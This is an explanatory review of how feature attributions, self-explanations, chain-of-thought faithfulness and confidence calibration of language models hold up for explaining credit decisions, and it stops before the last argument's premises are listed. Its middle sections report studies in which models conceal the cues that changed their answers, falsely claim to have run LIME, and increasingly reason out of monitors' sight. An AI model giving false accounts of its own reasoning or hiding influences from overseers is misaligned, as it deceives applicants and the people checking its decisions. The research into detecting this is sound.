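Even a perfectly computed attribution may not answer the question a person cares about. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which the journal PNAS published in 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some popular methods can do no better than guessing on certain questions about a model's behaviour. Their argument has these premises:

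1. The method is complete, so the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
2. The method is linear, so the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores.
3. The model comes from a rich class, which includes functions that rise in some places and fall in others. Neural networks easily qualify.
4. The question is about the model's behaviour near the input, and the baseline is further away.
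5. The person answering the question sees only the scores.

Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy the first two premises. Suppose, for example, that two credit models both give an applicant with an income of $40,000 an approval score of 0.3. The baseline applicant is identical except for an income of $70,000, and both models give that applicant a score of 0.8. The whole difference is due to income, so completeness requires an attribution of −0.5 for income in both models.

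In the first model, the approval score rises steadily with income and reaches 0.38 at $45,000. In the second, it dips to 0.2 at $45,000 and then climbs to 0.8. The applicant wants to know whether a $5,000 raise would help. The answer is yes for the first model and no for the second, but the explanation is −0.5 for both. Someone who sees −0.5 and answers "yes" with probability p is right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. Averaged over the two models, they are right half the time whatever p is, the same as if they had tossed a coin.

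The third premise guarantees that models like the second one are possible. Linearity extends the argument to several inputs, because it means that a model that adds up separate functions can be explained one function at a time. The theorem shows that the axioms can't guarantee a right answer, but it concerns the worst case, so attributions could still be useful for a typical credit model.

The theorem does not cover every question. In a linear model, the score rises by the same amount for every extra dollar, so the attribution shows whether a raise would help. Gradients are not complete, and they correctly answer questions about very small changes. Anyone who can run the model can enter an income of $45,000 and see the result. Leave-one-out does this, but only to test what happens without a given sentence.

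The theorem also applies to a small neural network for credit scoring, so it isn't specific to foundation models. But a lender that rents a language model has neither a linear model nor gradients, so it has to run the model again. If replies are sampled, each version needs about 200 runs for the difference between approval rates of 40% and 50% to be twice its standard error.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions, which have only one group of correlated features. Scores for individual features can't represent these functions, but scores for groups of features can. A group score suits the bankruptcy and the missed payments, which make more sense as a pair.

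### Stability and intervals

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes little. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, measure this with

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where φ(x) is the list of scores for input x, and x′ ranges over nearby inputs. Lower values mean more stability.

Stability and faithfulness are separate requirements. A method that gave every application the same scores would be perfectly stable but useless. Faithful advice must also sometimes change abruptly. Suppose a lender approves loans below $10,000 and, with collateral, above $30,000. Someone who asks for $12,000 should learn that a smaller loan would help, and someone who asks for $28,000 should learn that a larger one would, so the advice has to switch at some amount in between.

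Differences between models' attributions are hard to interpret too. In *Signal or noise?*, attributions for accurate heart-trace classifiers that differed only in their random starting point had a correlation of just 0.52. The attribution method may be unreliable, or the classifiers may have learned to use different parts of the trace.

It is clearly a defect, however, if the scores for one model and one input change whenever the explanation program runs. LIME has this problem because it picks its altered inputs at random. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, address it by putting intervals on the scores. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, describe the output y for an altered input z as

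y = w·z + ε, where the variance of ε is σ²/π(z)

Here w holds the scores, and π(z) is the closeness factor from ordinary LIME. The program starts with a broad distribution over w and σ² and updates it with the observed outputs. The centre of the updated distribution for each score is the usual LIME or SHAP score, and its spread gives an interval that contains the score with, for example, 95% probability.

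In one example, about predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, LIME gave contradictory scores with 100 and 2,000 altered inputs. The intervals from the smaller sample overlapped, so the ranking of features was still uncertain. The intervals from the larger sample were narrower and clearly identified the most important feature.

Slack and colleagues designed these methods for classifiers that always return the same output for the same input. With a language model, the scores vary both because the program samples the altered prompts and because the model samples its replies. Their formula for a score's variance can be extended to separate the two. Suppose all altered prompts count equally, there are N of them, and the program averages m replies to each. Let b² be the average squared error of the linear formula when it predicts the model's average output, and let τ² be the variance of a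 single reply around that average. Then

variance of a score ≈ 4(b² + τ²/m) / N

Suppose the output is 1 for "decline" and 0 otherwise, the model declines about 60% of the time (so τ² is 0.24), and b² is 0.01. With 200 altered prompts and one reply to each, the 95% interval extends 0.14 on either side of the score. If every prompt returned its average output, the interval would extend only 0.03, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from sampling the replies.

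For a fixed number of model calls, new prompts narrow the interval more than repeats do, because repeats reduce only the τ² term. The program still needs some repeats to estimate τ² separately from the variation between prompts. With five sentences, it could try all 32 subsets. This would remove the variation from choosing prompts, but the scores would still vary with the replies.

Slack and colleagues also use the size of the error ε to judge how well the linear formula fits the model. When replies are sampled, a large ε may only mean that the replies vary. A narrow interval does not prove that an explanation is faithful, either. For example, a version of LIME that stays very close to the original application would produce narrow intervals around zero for the bankruptcy and the missed payments.

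### What financial regulators require

These weaknesses matter in finance, where a lender may have a legal duty to give reasons. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that current methods cannot meet regulators' requirements for explaining language models. They cite frameworks from the European Union, the United States, Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong, and from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. They point out that the computation needed for exact Shapley values doubles with every added token, that LIME's rankings vary between runs, and that models often omit real influences when explaining their own outputs.

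This evidence shows that exact Shapley values for single tokens take too much computation to be practical, and that a lender can't trust LIME or a self-explanation without checking it. It doesn't rule out every method. Scoring whole sentences takes less computation, and intervals show when a ranking is too uncertain to use.

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, are more optimistic. They prove that baseline Shapley values, which replace missing words with those of a neutral text, satisfy axioms based on financial knowledge. One axiom requires that a word's score not be negative if the word never lowers the output relative to its replacement, whatever the rest of the text. This follows easily because a Shapley value is an average of such differences. In a sentence reporting strong earnings for this quarter, "strong" got 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. These scores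 add up to 0.98, the difference between the sentence's sentiment score of 0.94 and the neutral text's −0.04.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues. In this example Chen and Guo have one repeatable number to explain because they use FinBERT, a language model adapted to classify financial text as positive, neutral or negative. The axiom also applies only where the model behaves as expected. For example, "strong" should raise the score before "earnings" but not before "headwinds".

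In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help them. According to an appendix to the regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender can't just tick the closest reason on a form if it didn't actually use that factor. The rule therefore requires a faithful account of a few factors, but not a score for every word.

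A 2022 CFPB circular explicitly applied this duty to complex algorithms. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty itself remains. The European Union's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk (WitnessAI, *explainable ai in finance*), so Article 86 can apply to a refusal of credit.

Other documents in the dispute give weaker support to a legal mandate. Chen and Guo cite a handbook on model risk from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. The handbook covers how banks manage their models rather than their obligations to applicants. WitnessAI also reports that updated US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI. According to Meta Intelligence's summary, a BIS paper warns that LIME and SHAP are imprecise and unstable, and suggests that regulators may have to accept some trade-off.

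Guo and colleagues are right to doubt that lenders can meet the strictest of these rules by running a standard explanation method on a language model, because nobody has shown that such a method reliably identifies the factors behind a refusal of credit. But it is too strong to say that lenders cannot meet Regulation B this way, since it lets them choose their method and requires only a few reasons. A lender could remove each candidate reason, alone and in combination with others, and run the model many times to see whether the refusals stop.

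Satisfying the axioms would not settle which reasons to report either. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that technical explanations don't give credit applicants knowledge they can act on. Shanklin and colleagues give an example involving baseline Shapley values, which researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit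 use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

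## Explanations that the model writes about itself

A user can ask a language model why it declined a loan and get a reply with a single prompt, whereas a conventional classifier outputs only a score for each label. The model may write out its reasoning before it decides, which researchers call a chain of thought, or it may decide first and justify the decision afterwards, as in a letter to the applicant. The user may also ask it to score each part of the application by importance. The resulting list looks like the output of LIME, but the model writes the scores as text, without being rerun on altered versions of the application.

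Each token a model generates becomes input for the tokens after it, so reasoning written before a decision can influence that decision, while a justification or a list of scores written afterwards can't. An explanation written afterwards is accurate only if the model can somehow report on a decision it has already made.

Suppose the letter gives the applicant's low income as the reason for refusal. The lender runs the model 200 times with the income line and 200 times without it, and the model refuses 60% of the time in both cases. The letter looks unfaithful, but a bankruptcy or a payslip elsewhere in the application could be masking the effect of the income line, so the lender also has to delete that line together with others. If the income line never makes a difference, the letter is plausible but unfaithful.

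### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model's account of its own answer can't describe how the model produced it. The argument has four steps:

1. To explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts one token after another, just as it did for the answer itself.
2. A real explanation of the process would draw on the training data, the weights or the activations (the numbers computed inside the model) that produced the answer.
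3. The model has no access to this information when it writes the explanation.
4. The explanation therefore cannot reflect the process, accurately or otherwise.

Sarkar calls a model's explanations of its own answers "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe, even when one prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation. One of the paper's examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were.

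Sarkar still thinks these texts can be useful. Someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a model mostly needs to know what the formula does, not how the model came up with it. Arguments for and against an answer can also help people think critically about it. A lender that refuses a loan needs more, because Regulation B requires it to state the factors actually considered, and a good argument for the refusal may not mention them.

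The third step is the weakest. When a model writes a letter after deciding in the same conversation, its attention layers use the keys and values they computed for the application and the decision, so some of the relevant activations are still available. The model also has the same weights, and whatever makes its decisions depend on debts could also lead it to write, correctly, that they do. Self-explanations could therefore be accurate, but it takes experiments to find out whether they are.

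### Self-explanations of matching records

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, for example a listing for a Nikon D850 camera and one for a Nikon D750. The answer is yes or no, so the older explanation methods work with little adaptation.

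The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Seven came from standard benchmarks. The researchers created the other three so that the models could not have seen them in training. These three were a dataset of fictional books, one of fictional car parts, and a stress test with 105 fields per record. Each model had to give its answer, a score for every field or word, and a counterfactual. The researchers used three prompts: bare instructions, instructions with ten worked examples, and a request to reason step by step. None of the prompts specified how to calculate the scores.

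The rankings of fields often changed with the prompt. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama and averaged about 0.6 for GPT-5. At 0.6, two rankings order four in five pairs of fields the same way. This instability is a warning sign but does not prove error, because a different prompt might also change what the model's answer depends on.

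To test faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues ran deletion tests and measured the area under the curve of the model's F1 score. They also applied each counterfactual and checked whether the answer changed. They compared the self-explanations with three post-hoc methods:

- LEMON is a version of LIME for pairs of records.
- CERTA copies values from other records until the answer changes, and counts how often each field was necessary for the change.
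- MINUN looks for the shortest series of word edits that changes the answer.

| Test | Self-explanations | Post-hoc methods and Ellmer |
|---|---|---|
| Area after deleting fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | below 0.10 |
| Area after deleting words (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | below 0.10 |
| Field changes that reversed the answer | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |
| Word changes that reversed the answer | comparable but generally lower | 67% to 100% |

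The last column shows Ellmer, a hybrid method that the same researchers designed. The post-hoc methods won every comparison, much as MExGen beat most of the self-rankings in the tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. The gap varied. For scores on single words, it was 0.048 between GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and LEMON, and 0.247 between Llama with the bare prompt and CERTA.

The counterfactual test also favours CERTA, which tries each change on the model before reporting it, so its changes worked every time. The language models had to propose changes without trying them, and for whole fields they were still right in about two-thirds to four-fifths of cases. This is the best evidence in the study against the claim that self-explanations can't be accurate, but it doesn't show that the models have special knowledge of themselves. Anyone who knows cameras could guess that changing "D850"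 to "D750" would turn a mismatch into a match. A test of self-knowledge would have to compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it.

The parts of a self-explanation were also often inconsistent with each other. On average, the words a model changed in its counterfactual had at most a quarter of the total importance it had assigned to words. For whole fields, the share was 72% to 78% for one of the two closed models and 28% to 43% for the other, but the paper's text and figure are inconsistent about which model had which range. The rankings from field scores and word scores were often unrelated too, although CERTA's were only modestly better, with average correlations of 0.15 to 0.35.

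With two of the three prompts, Claude's scores were far less faithful when its answer was wrong than when it was right, by at least 0.47 on the deletion test. The other two models and the post-hoc methods showed almost no such difference. A lender would want to avoid Claude's pattern, because mistaken refusals most need an accurate explanation.

Finally, the researchers asked each model 20 times how it had calculated its scores. GPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME, and quoted the formula, though several replies described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb based on which fields differed, and added that it had not run the full LIME algorithm. Llama named at least seven methods, including word overlap and alphabetical distance. None of the models had run LIME, so GPT-5's usual answer was a plausible but false explanation of the kind Sarkar warns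 about.

### How Ellmer combines the two approaches

A self-explanation arrives with the answer in a single call, while a post-hoc method needs many. Ellmer uses the self-explanations to decide what the post-hoc method should test:

1. Ask the model for importance scores with each of the three prompts.
2. Take the top k fields or words from each list, and keep the k that appear most often. At the start, k is half the number of fields, or five words.
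3. Check that the scores of the chosen parts add up to at least 0.5. If they don't, increase k.
4. Run LEMON, CERTA or MINUN, but alter only the chosen parts.

For an application with 12 fields, Ellmer would start with six of them. A method that tried every combination would then need 64 versions of the application instead of 4,096.

When the hybrid method Ellmer used CERTA as its post-hoc method, its faithfulness scores were within 0.01 of CERTA's on average, and all of its counterfactuals worked. In their results, Teofili and colleagues report that the hybrid used 10 to 100 times fewer tokens than the full post-hoc methods, but their abstract gives a lower figure of up to 10 times.

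Ellmer never tests a field that the self-explanations leave out, which is an obvious weakness. If the applicant's postcode led to the refusal but the model ranked income, debts and employment highest every time, Ellmer would divide the credit among those three. The check in step 3 wouldn't catch the omission, because it uses the model's own scores. Such omissions may be rare with product records, where the model number is often both the obvious reason and the real one, but they could be more common in lending, where a model might be influenced by details that nobody would put in a letter.

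### Hints that change the answer

Researchers look for such omissions with hint experiments. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches where the reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of adding a cue to a prompt and checking whether it appears in the model's written reasoning. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that cues such as a suggested answer changed models' answers but never appeared in the reasoning. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested three of these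 models with cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". The reasoning models described the cue's influence much more reliably than ordinary models. But when Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints in words changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. It also depended on the hint:

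| What the hint said | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorization | 79% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 78% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 70% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |

These percentages depend heavily on the counting method. For the professor hint, a procedure that began with a keyword search gave 97%, while a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint gave the 54% in the table. The two results can differ because a chain of thought can mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent analysis. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young lists more explicit hints, a broader criterion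 and possible updates to the model as likely reasons.

Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. When Young's sixth manipulation only reordered the options, 3% of answers switched to the target, compared with 11% for the hint about an earlier conversation. If 3% would have switched anyway, more than a quarter of the switches in the table's last row were not caused by the hint, and the reasoning correctly omitted it in those cases.

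Young also searched for keywords and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that the models systematically suppress the information. That conclusion is too strong, because the prompt asked the models to select one option and gave them no reason to discuss the hint. Still, applicants receive only the letter, and a lender that reads only the letters could miss influences that the model had written down in its chain of thought.

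A chain of thought may mention a piece of information without recording the decision to act on it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) measured how often that decision appears. They asked 15 models with public weights about matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included a cue to the user's views. The cue was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search through the user's email.

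Every model was less likely to record its decision to tailor its answer when the cue came from a tool than when the same wording came in a message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tools and messages by at most 7 points.

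Each question had two sides and only about half of the answers followed the cue, so some must have matched it by chance. But chance alone wouldn't explain why the gap went in the same direction for all 15 models. A lending agent that fetches bank records and emails gets most of its information through tools, so its reasoning may be less complete than these models' reasoning about a user's message.

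### When the reasoning causes the decision

Sarkar's argument is least convincing for reasoning written before the answer, because that text can be part of the process that produces the answer. Let x be the application and r a possible chain of thought. Then

p(decline | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(decline | x, r)

where the sum runs over all possible chains of thought. The application can affect the decision through the reasoning, by changing p(r | x), or directly, by changing p(decline | x, r) while the reasoning stays the same.

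One can test whether the written reasoning affects the answer by editing r and leaving x unchanged. If the answer changes, the reasoning is one of its causes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues ran this test on Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

Reasoning that affects the model's decision can still be misleading. Suppose a bankruptcy makes the model more likely to write "the income is too low for this loan", and that sentence makes it decline. Editing the sentence would change the decision, so the reasoning passes the test, but it never mentions the bankruptcy. To detect this, researchers also have to change the application and see how the reasoning changes, as hint experiments do with the prompt.

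A cue may also let the model bypass its reasoning. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 100 questions with and without a cue, and far fewer of its written steps affected the answer when the cue was present. The paper describes the sample as too small for strong conclusions, but the result is consistent with the model taking its answer directly from the cue and then writing reasoning to fit it.

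Checking that a model's written reasoning is sound doesn't show that the model used it to reach its answer. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tested whether a separate program could recover the answer from the written steps alone. When GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly, the program succeeded for 98% of school maths problems and 39% of questions that required facts from several documents. The maths steps were therefore almost always enough to reach the answer, but the model might have found it another way.

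This possibility matters more as models need less written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) linked this ability to better pretraining and some changes in model architecture. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains.

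A current model can probably make many loan decisions without writing out any reasoning, so the reasoning it does write may not affect the decision. Before quoting that reasoning to an applicant, the lender should edit it and check whether the refusals change. If the provider's interface doesn't accept edited reasoning, the lender can only alter the application and count the refusals.

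## Calibration of a language model's confidence

A lender that knows why a model refused a loan still needs to know how likely the refusal is to be right. A conventional classifier gives each decision a number, such as 0.83, which the lender can compare with the outcomes of past cases. For a language model, several numbers could count as its confidence, and some of them are only weakly related to whether the answer is correct.

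### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated classifier as one for which, at every confidence level p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To check this, researchers usually sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

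ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here bin m holds nₘ of the n predictions. Two other common measures don't need bins. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

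Suppose a model answers ten questions about an applicant's documents and gets six right. The table compares three sets of confidences for these answers, with each confidence level in its own bin.

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five answers (all correct), 0.3 for the other five (one correct) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 for the first five, 0.9 for the other five | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
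| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The constant guess of 0.6 has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers the lender should recheck. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes the same point about a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day. The second row's confidences rank the answers as well as the first row's, so the AUROC is the same, but they would lead the lender to trust five answers of which only one is right. ECE also depends on the bins. If all ten predictions shared one bin, the first row would also have an ECE of 0, since its average confidence is 0.6.

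### Why one number can repair a classifier

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the accurate image classifiers of their day were badly overconfident. One 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 categories had an expected calibration error of 16.5%. A method called temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%.

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's raw scores by the same number, T, before the softmax. The developer chooses the T that maximizes the average log probability of the correct labels on held-out examples. Suppose the lender's classifier gives a confidence of 0.95 to a group of decisions, and 80% of them are correct. With two labels, a confidence of p corresponds to a difference of log(p/(1 − p)) between the raw scores, which is 2.94 for 0.95 and 1.39 for 0.8. A T of 2.12 therefore lowers this group's confidence to 0.8, and it also lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.90.

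One number is enough to correct a classifier's confidence if the classifier is overconfident in much the same way everywhere. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues suggest that this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. When they fitted a separate factor for each category, the factors were almost equal. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers, overfitted the held-out examples and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

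Dividing the scores by T never changes which label ranks highest, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. With two labels, it doesn't change the AUROC either, so it can't fix confidences that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling should change only the reported confidence, but raising the temperature at which a language model samples its text changes what it writes.

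### Four candidates for the confidence of an answer

The most obvious measure of confidence is the probability of the whole reply. This is the product of the token probabilities, so a long refusal gets a far lower probability than a short one, even though the decision is the same. Taking the average per token (the geometric mean) removes the effect of length but can hide a guess. If a 20-token sentence states the applicant's income, and the figure has a probability of 0.3 while the other 19 tokens have 0.99 each, the average is still 0.93.

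The probability of an answer is split among its paraphrases. Suppose a model names George Washington as the first US president 60% of the time, in three wordings with probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and replies "John Adams" the other 40% of the time. The most probable single reply is wrong. Grouping replies by meaning and adding their probabilities solves this problem. Kalai and Vempala note that very simple language models, which predict each token from the previous two, are naturally calibrated at the token level but still mostly write gibberish.

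A second candidate avoids both problems by turning the question back into classification. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) lists the possible answers in the prompt as (A), (B) and (C), and uses the probability of the letter as the confidence. Every option is then one token long and has one wording. But these probabilities show only how the listed options compare with one another. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" considerably reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the paper's largest model was biased against choosing it. A lender that offers only "approve" and "decline" would get a confident answer for an application that needs another payslip.

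The third candidate works for free text. The model first answers the question, then a new prompt shows it that answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. Kadavath and colleagues call the probability the model assigns to "true" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Calibration improved with 20 examples, and P(True) separated right from wrong short answers better when the prompt also showed five answers the model had sampled. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

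Measuring confidence with P(True) or option letters requires token probabilities, which many providers no longer return. With text-only access, the lender could ask for the letter many times and count how often each one appears. If the true probability is 0.8, 100 runs would give an estimate that is usually within 0.08 of it.

Verbalized confidence needs only one call, in which the model generates a confidence level such as "85%" as text. This figure need not match the probabilities of the answers. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes such figures as generally miscalibrated. In one of its examples, a model outputs a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, followed by the claim that it is "100% confident".

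### What post-training did to calibration

In one of the first studies of generated answers, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were not well calibrated on question answering. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that a pretrained model with 52 billion parameters was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt.

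Post-training undid much of this calibration. The confidences of Kadavath and colleagues' models looked very poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning, though dividing the raw scores by 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. In a similar comparison from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, the pretrained model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam and the model after reinforcement learning was clearly worse.

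Suppose "decline" is right for 70% of the applications that a model can't tell apart, and the model gives it probability p. In pretraining, the average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. A loss is called proper if, like this one, it is lowest when the model's probability matches the true frequency. If reinforcement learning instead gives one point for each right answer, the average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so the best policy is to answer "decline" every time.

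*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this account by comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on examples of good replies were both trained with proper losses. They were better calibrated than the third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to prefer the better of two replies, and its loss is not proper. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), DPO also had the worst calibration of the methods compared.

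*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for the Qwen3 models. The post-trained versions had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the pretrained ones, at every size and with all three ways of estimating confidence. Post-training covers many procedures, and the calculation above applies only to rewards that favour the most likely answer. The lender should therefore measure calibration for the model it uses, and measure it again when the provider replaces the model. Calibration can change a lot between versions. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers with a probability of about 0.96 were correct 93% of the time for GPT-4 but only 55% of the time for GPT-3.5.

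### Confident errors in recent models

Outsiders can't repeat the GPT-4 comparison on most of today's leading closed models because they can't get the probabilities, but they can still examine the wording of the answers. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones without being asked to. Hedging was therefore only a weak sign of error, with an AUROC of 0.56 when used as a confidence score, where 0.5 is chance.

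Another option is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This catches guesses that vary from run to run, but not errors that the model repeats. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of one group of confident errors by instruction-trained models persisted when the models were sampled ten more times. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.54 for a Mistral model and 0.52 for a Qwen model. The spread of probability over the remaining tokens did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, but measuring it requires access to token probabilities. Both models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so results may be better for leading models.

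### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

When a model's confidence estimates are poor, training may improve them. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, before answering a question, the probability that it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on school maths problems.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models learn from such training. They tested ten small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They measured a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with this accuracy. They then trained each model, with a small added component that outputs a number, to predict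 its own accuracy. On topics left out of the training data, the correlation rose to 0.73. Part of the gain may come from reading the number directly from the added component instead of asking the model to write it.

Yax and colleagues also compared the trained confidence with the consistency of the model's answers, defined as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. It takes no account of which option is correct. If a model gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

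On arithmetic questions that closely resembled its training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics the model had not trained on, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. It gave high confidence to many medical questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. Across all ten models, confidence correlated less with accuracy and more with consistency as the questions became less like the training data.

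Yax and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model can favour a false answer as firmly as a true one, and that its internal states may look the same in both cases. If they are right, a lender could train a model to recognize its typical mistakes on ordinary personal loans, but for a new type of loan its confidence would mostly reflect how firmly it favours one answer. The experiment covered only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without written reasoning, so the pattern may differ for longer answers.

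Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results on transfer in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train models to decide whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger system. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the F1 score of these decisions on maths problems rose from 0.51 to 0.80, with no loss of problem-solving ability, and the skill carried over to the other datasets they tried. This is compatible with the findings of Yax and colleagues, since a model that relied on consistency would also show some transfer. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed scored almost as high, at 0.78, but took more computation.

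### The argument that calibrated models must hallucinate

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement generated by a model. Kalai and Vempala argue that a pretrained model has to produce some hallucinations if it is calibrated, even when its training data contains no errors. The argument rests on these premises:

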